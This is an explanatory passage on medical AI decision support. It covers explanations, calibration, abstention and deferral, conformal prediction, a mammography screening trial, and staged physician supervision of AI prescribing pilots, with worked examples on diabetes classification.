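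Explanations have also been tested in treatment decisions. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 patients with type 2 diabetes and compared their choices with those of three specialists. The average difference was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 units with the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 units when the clinicians also saw which factors had influenced the recommendation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. The clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

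For ten cases, the team then shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that real factors appeared with the wrong contributions. The AI still recommended a dose as before. The benefit of its help shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for clinicians with one to three years of experience. Doctors evidently read explanations, and nonsensical ones can make sound advice less useful. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may only mean that clinicians reasonably became less confident.

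Experts reviewed the normal explanations in this experiment during development, and the team added constraints until the output agreed with medical knowledge. These constraints make the explanations more plausible but may make them less faithful to what the network learned. For example, the method could no longer report that a rise in blood sugar had lowered the recommended dose. If the network had learned such a faulty pattern, the clinicians would have seen a reassuring explanation instead.

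### Fifty-one imaging studies

Most published results on explanations sound more favourable than the results of these experiments. Ud Din and colleagues sorted the findings of the 51 imaging studies they examined by what the researchers measured. The table includes only studies that used a dedicated measure. "Safety" means keeping doctors from accepting wrong predictions.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
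|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions and accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate what explanations do. One of the review's examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, which came mostly from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias, and 33 of the 51 (65 percent) involved ten clinicians or fewer. Doctors' opinions are also a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood the AI's output.

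Only six studies explicitly tested safety, the outcome that matters most for a doctor facing a wrong diagnosis. Two of them had negative results, and in one of those, ten clinicians complied with the AI 86 percent of the time, even on cases it had misclassified. No study measured whether patients did better, and none followed doctors long enough to see whether they learned when to rely on explanations or stopped reading them.

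Ud Din and colleagues also compared types of explanation. Heat maps and similar methods appeared in 37 studies, and in the more rigorous ones they seldom improved decisions. Explanations based on examples (11 studies) and on clinical concepts (6 studies) looked more promising. The reviewers think examples make doctors compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted area.

The evidence for this ranking is thin. In the strongest study of examples, counterfactual images gave 118 participants more trust and satisfaction than LIME or another highlighting method, but none were medical experts. In the largest study of concepts, 46 clinicians at six hospitals rated explanations of ultrasound images. Most found them useful, but that doesn't show they diagnosed more accurately. For prostate scans, ten radiologists did not benefit from highlighting methods, while seven in a different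 study scored scans more accurately with concepts. In a study with six clinicians, concept scores and prototypes raised confidence in both right and wrong predictions. Among Xu's lay participants, similar images did slightly more harm than heat maps when the AI was wrong.

The two studies with positive results for safety, both small, had doctors weigh evidence before accepting an answer, rather than simply attaching an explanation to a diagnosis. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against the diagnosis, and they became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of highlighted images, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent without signs of complacency. For the man of 38, a screen designed this way might set his weight loss and low BMI against the fact that most people diagnosed with diabetes at his age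 have type 2, and leave his doctor to decide whether to order the antibody test.

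## What else can help a doctor know when to rely on a model?

For that decision, the score of 0.83 is useful even without reasons if about 83 of every 100 patients who receive it turn out to have type 1 diabetes. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match the observed frequencies like this. Anyone with enough past scores and confirmed diagnoses can check a model's calibration, even if the model is a black box.

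### Calibration

A clinic can check this by grouping past patients by score and counting how many in each group had the disease. Suppose it tests the 98 percent accurate network this way on 1,000 adults with diabetes, of whom 100 have type 1. The figures below are invented to fit the earlier example, with 98 cases found, 2 missed and 18 false alarms.

| Average stated risk | Patients | Have type 1 | Observed share |
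|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 860 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| 83% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 99% | 76 | 72 | 95% |

In this clinic, a score of 0.83 means a chance of about 65 percent. That estimate comes from only 40 patients, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 78 percent. The simplest fix is to show doctors the observed percentage instead of the model's score.

Developers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error. It is the gap between stated and observed risk in each row, averaged with more weight for rows with more patients:

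error = Σ (patients in row / all patients) × |observed share − stated risk|

Here it comes to only 2.4 percentage points because most of the patients are in the first row, where the network was unlikely to make large errors. In the row that applies to the man of 38, the error is 18 points.

Calibration also depends on the clinic. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a paper on AI and brain scans, notes that decisions based on a model's probabilities change with the balance of diagnoses. Suppose a score of 0.83 corresponds to an 83 percent chance of type 1 at a clinic where 10 percent of patients have it. At a second clinic, the patients are otherwise similar but only 2 percent have type 1. The starting odds there are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 9, so the same score corresponds to a 47 percent chance.

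A calibration check shows when scores are too high or too low for a whole group of patients. A doctor can't use it to identify which 14 of the 40 patients in the third row don't have type 1. It also doesn't show when a subgroup's risk is far from the row's average, unless someone makes a separate table for that subgroup.

### Similar past cases

Local reliability is an attempt to get closer to the individual. A program describes each past patient with a confirmed diagnosis as a list of numbers, finds the k patients whose lists are closest to the new patient's, and reports how often the model was right about them:

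local reliability = correct diagnoses among the k nearest patients / k

If the network was right about 41 of the 50 patients most similar to the new one, its estimated accuracy is 82 percent, with an interval from 69 to 90 percent. Using 500 patients would narrow the interval, but the additional patients would be less like the new one. Someone also has to choose how to measure similarity. The measure could use values from the record, such as age and BMI, or the network's internal values, which similar-case retrieval also uses.

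People in the experiment by Gurney and colleagues made better decisions when given local reliability than when given overall accuracy. Local reliability can reveal errors that are common among similar patients, but it can wrongly reassure a doctor when the error is rare among them. For a 56-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and a high BMI, most of the nearest patients would have type 2, so the program would report that a "no" is almost always right. To warn her doctor, it would have to count only the similar patients who had type 1. That takes a register of thousands of people, including confirmed diagnoses for patients the network cleared, which few clinics have.

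Even an accurate probability helps only if people use it well, and how well they use it seems to vary by task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people puzzles with help from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each answer corrected 37.5 percent of its errors, compared with 16.2 percent for those who saw a written explanation. The differences between the kinds of help on these puzzles were not significant. On verbal logic questions, people who saw explanations got 72.5 percent of answers right, compared with 47.0 percent for those who saw probabilities. None of the tasks were medical, and different AI models supplied some of the help on the visual puzzles.

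### Passing uncertain cases to a doctor

A program can withhold the model's answer whenever the model is uncertain, so that people don't have to interpret a probability. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 patients, and the program passes the 100 least certain cases to a doctor. The benefit depends on how many of the 20 errors are among those 100 cases.

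| Where the errors are | In the 100 passed on | In the 900 kept | Accuracy on the 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in uncertain cases | 15 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Spread evenly | 2 | 18 | 98.0% |
| All in confident cases | 0 | 20 | 97.8% |

The doctor's own accuracy matters as well. In the first row, the model alone would have diagnosed 85 of the 100 difficult cases correctly, so a doctor who gets 90 right reduces total errors from 20 to 15. In the second row, the model would have gotten 98 right, so the same doctor raises total errors to 28.

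Real models can resemble the lower rows. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. One that combined records with chest X-rays had an average AUC of 0.739. As it withholds its least certain predictions, performance on the rest should improve, but averaged over the possible cut-offs, the AUC was 0.705. (Part of the fall arises because few patients with the condition may remain, which makes the AUC unstable.)

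The model's overall calibration error was only 2.1 points, but its error among patients who had the condition averaged 49 points. Lechuga López and colleagues call this severe miscalibration, which is an overstatement, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large error among these patients. If 10 percent of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 10 percent risk, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its stated risk is 90 points too low for each patient who has the condition. Whatever this error is called, it causes much the same problem for abstention. The program treats a stated risk of 10 percent as a fairly confident "no", so it decides these cases itself and refers patients with scores near 50 percent to a doctor.

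Recalibrating the model doesn't necessarily help. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's last sum z by a constant. This makes every score more or less extreme but leaves the cases in the same order of certainty, so the program refers the same patients to a doctor as before. In this test, temperature scaling left the AUC at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the AUC to 0.764, though the gains for individual conditions were rarely significant.

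Abstention therefore catches errors that the model makes with low confidence but misses those it makes with high confidence. The choice of confidence measure also matters. *Answer or Defer?* cites a comparison of nine ways to estimate the confidence of medical image models. The nine methods differed most on high-confidence answers, which are the ones a clinician would act on.

### When the screen says that the model defers

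Calculations like those above assume that when an AI passes a case to a doctor, the doctor handles it as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, who chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. As in Jabbour's earlier experiment with heat maps, an AI scored each patient for three possible causes. About half of the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the program hid misleading scores and displayed "the model defers to you". The table covers the diagnoses for which the program would hide the score.

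| | No AI | All scores shown | Misleading scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores prevented the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, which made the program better than any real one could be. It withheld every wrong score, and only about 11 percent of the scores it withheld were correct. So the missed treatments came from how clinicians reacted to the message. Some may have read it as a "no", although all had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't. Others may have thought first of the diseases whose scores they could see.

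The rise in missed treatments was significant, but the remaining 7-point gap in accuracy was not. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, which could account for some of the difference. With AI, the share of missed treatments was 13 points higher among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and 2 points higher among those who had. That suggests people can learn what the message means, but the experienced group also had more physicians and older clinicians.

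A message that tells the doctor what to do next might work better. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking for more information about the patient from handing the case to a clinician, which most tests of abstention treat as the same response. For an adult with an uncertain type of diabetes, "order an antibody test" is more useful than "the model defers to you", and a doctor is less likely to mistake it for a "no". The paper also cites evidence that medical language models that diagnose well don't necessarily abstain when they should.

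### Systems that learn when to defer

An uncertain model may still be more accurate than a tired doctor. *MPD²-Router* (2026) points out that a system in a clinic has to judge both whether the model is unsure and whether the doctor is likely to improve the result. Methods that do this are called learning-to-defer methods.

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes a system of this kind from Google called CoDoC. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, but not the image. CoDoC learns how the AI's accuracy compares with that of clinicians at each level of the score, and a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it. If the AI was right in 60 percent of cases with scores near 0.5 and clinicians were right in 75 percent, CoDoC sends such cases to a clinician. Where the AI was more accurate,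 usually at very low and very high scores, CoDoC uses the AI's answer.

On stored mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25 percent fewer false positives than the usual procedure without missing more cancers. In simulations using it, clinicians had to read two thirds fewer cases. On tuberculosis X-rays, it reduced false positives with three of the five commercial AI products tested. The clinicians in these records had given their opinions without knowing that a program would later defer to them. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that telling them this could have changed some of those opinions.

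CoDoC catches the AI's errors at scores where clinicians have done better than the AI. Because it uses only the score, it treats all patients with a score of 0.02 alike. If the AI confidently clears an unusual patient whose illness a doctor would have recognised, CoDoC can't catch the mistake.

According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, a 2025 Dutch test used a simpler rule, in which the AI decided alone whether to recall a woman for more tests if it was confident either way, and two radiologists read the rest. The test covered 41,469 stored mammograms from 15,522 women, including 332 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening. Radiologists would still have had to read 61.9 percent of the examinations, and *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that detection and recall stayed comparable to ordinary double reading.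 Healthcare in Europe shows the one cancer detected at screening that this procedure would have missed, in a woman of 52 whom the radiologists had recalled and the AI would confidently have cleared. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, a researcher said it was too early to send women home on the AI's decision alone.

### Conformal prediction

Unlike these rules, conformal prediction guarantees a particular error rate by letting the model list more than one diagnosis. A developer who wants the list to include the correct diagnosis for 99 percent of patients would proceed as follows.

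1. Set aside 999 patients with confirmed diagnoses whom the network did not see in training.
2. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A high result means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the results and take the 990th smallest as the cut-off q. In general, with n patients and a permitted error rate α, it is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
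4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than q.

Suppose q is 0.70, so the list includes any diagnosis with a probability of at least 30 percent. The 38-year-old man's probabilities are 83 percent for type 1 and 17 percent for type 2, so his doctor sees only "type 1". If a patient's probabilities are 60 and 40 percent, the doctor sees both types and knows that the network's output doesn't settle the diagnosis.

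If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the 999, that patient's result is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions. It has a 99 percent chance of falling within the first 990, in which case the list includes the correct diagnosis. This guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, although a poor one will often list both types.

But the 99 percent is an average over everybody. Among 10,000 adults, 100 can get a list without the correct diagnosis, and the 40 people with type 1 who are over 50 and overweight could all be among those 100. A developer can set a separate cut-off for a subgroup, but needs at least 99 patients from it with confirmed diagnoses to guarantee 99 percent without listing every diagnosis. With only 40 patients, step 3 would require the 41st smallest result, which doesn't exist. A guarantee for one individual would require many patients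 exactly like that individual.

The argument also fails if new patients differ from the 999. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point about such guarantees when a model moves to another hospital, and *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that they are weaker than they appear when clinical data shift. Under familiar conditions, conformal prediction limits the total number of errors but does not control which patients they affect.

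### What a trial of outcomes adds

Patients care about what happens to them, but every figure so far has concerned the model or a single decision. The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial compared screening with AI against the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

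The AI sorted examinations into those that one radiologist would read and those that two would. It also helped the radiologists detect cancers, which an AI normally does in mammography by marking suspicious areas. A mark shows a radiologist where to look but not why the area might be cancer.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
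| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were 12 percent less common with AI. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so this difference was not statistically significant, though the improvement in detection was. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse on interval cancers.

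Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and roughly 340 cancers detected at screening with AI and 260 without. AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared before the next round. Finding them early may still help, but some might never have harmed the woman, and the published results don't distinguish between the two.

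A trial like this can catch problems that tests on stored images can't, because it includes what the radiologists did with the AI's help. If they had trusted it too much, or become careless when reading alone, the damage could have shown up as interval cancers. The trial doesn't show which of the AI's two tasks produced the benefit. It also tested only one product, which *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies as Transpara 1.7.0. Results may differ with a later version or in another country's screening programme.

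A woman with a clear result also can't learn from the trial whether that result is correct. Screening with AI missed about one cancer in five, and the trial's averages can't be used to work out which women had the missed cancers. Her radiologist has good reason to use the procedure but still has to look at her mammogram.

### Checking a model locally, before and after

A hospital that buys a well-tested model can first run it silently, so that it scores local patients without affecting their care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a test of Google's mammography system in England's National Health Service. On 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services, the system detected 54.1 percent of cancers over 39 months of follow-up, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist. Its specificity was slightly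 lower, at 94.3 percent against 95.2 percent. When the system then ran silently at 12 sites, the threshold needed resetting because the data had shifted enough that the system would otherwise have recalled a different share of women than its developers intended.

Silent running detects this kind of shift quickly because it requires only the model's scores. Measuring local sensitivity takes far longer because cancers are rare. The 12 sites had 9,266 cases in total. At the first readers' detection rate of about 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women, that is around 70 cancers, or about six per site, which is enough to reveal a disastrous failure but little else.

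Once the model is in use, the hospital can monitor how often it flags patients. The diabetes network should flag about 116 of every 1,000 adults, and chance alone would rarely move that number below 96 or above 136. If it rises to 160, something has changed, perhaps the patients or the laboratory's units for HbA1c. But if an update made the network miss every person with type 1 who is over 50 and overweight, the count would fall by fewer than three in 1,000, and nobody would notice. To find the problem, the hospital would have to test people the network had cleared.

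### Supervision that loosens with a track record

Doctors can also check every output at first and fewer as they come to trust the model, much as they supervise a new colleague. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how Utah is trying this with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

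The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Agreement is weaker evidence than a confirmed result, particularly if the clinicians saw the AI's choice before making their own. The first stage is also small, so even if physicians found no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, uses the same approach on a larger scale. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board nevertheless recommended suspending the pilot. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the law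 firm Hooper Lundy, reports this recommendation and adds that the reported incidents posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that each such agreement is "a controlled test" of safety and governance.

Staged supervision catches frequent mistakes early if a reviewer can recognise them, but rare ones can easily fall outside the reviewed period. For every 10,000 adults, the diabetes network misses 14 people with type 1 who are over 50 and overweight, so there is about an even chance that the first 500 adults would include none of them. If one were included, the reviewing doctor might well make the same mistake.

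The approach suits acne creams because a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can usually correct it. But if a network wrongly clears a child with new type 1 diabetes, the child may develop ketoacidosis before anyone reviews the case.
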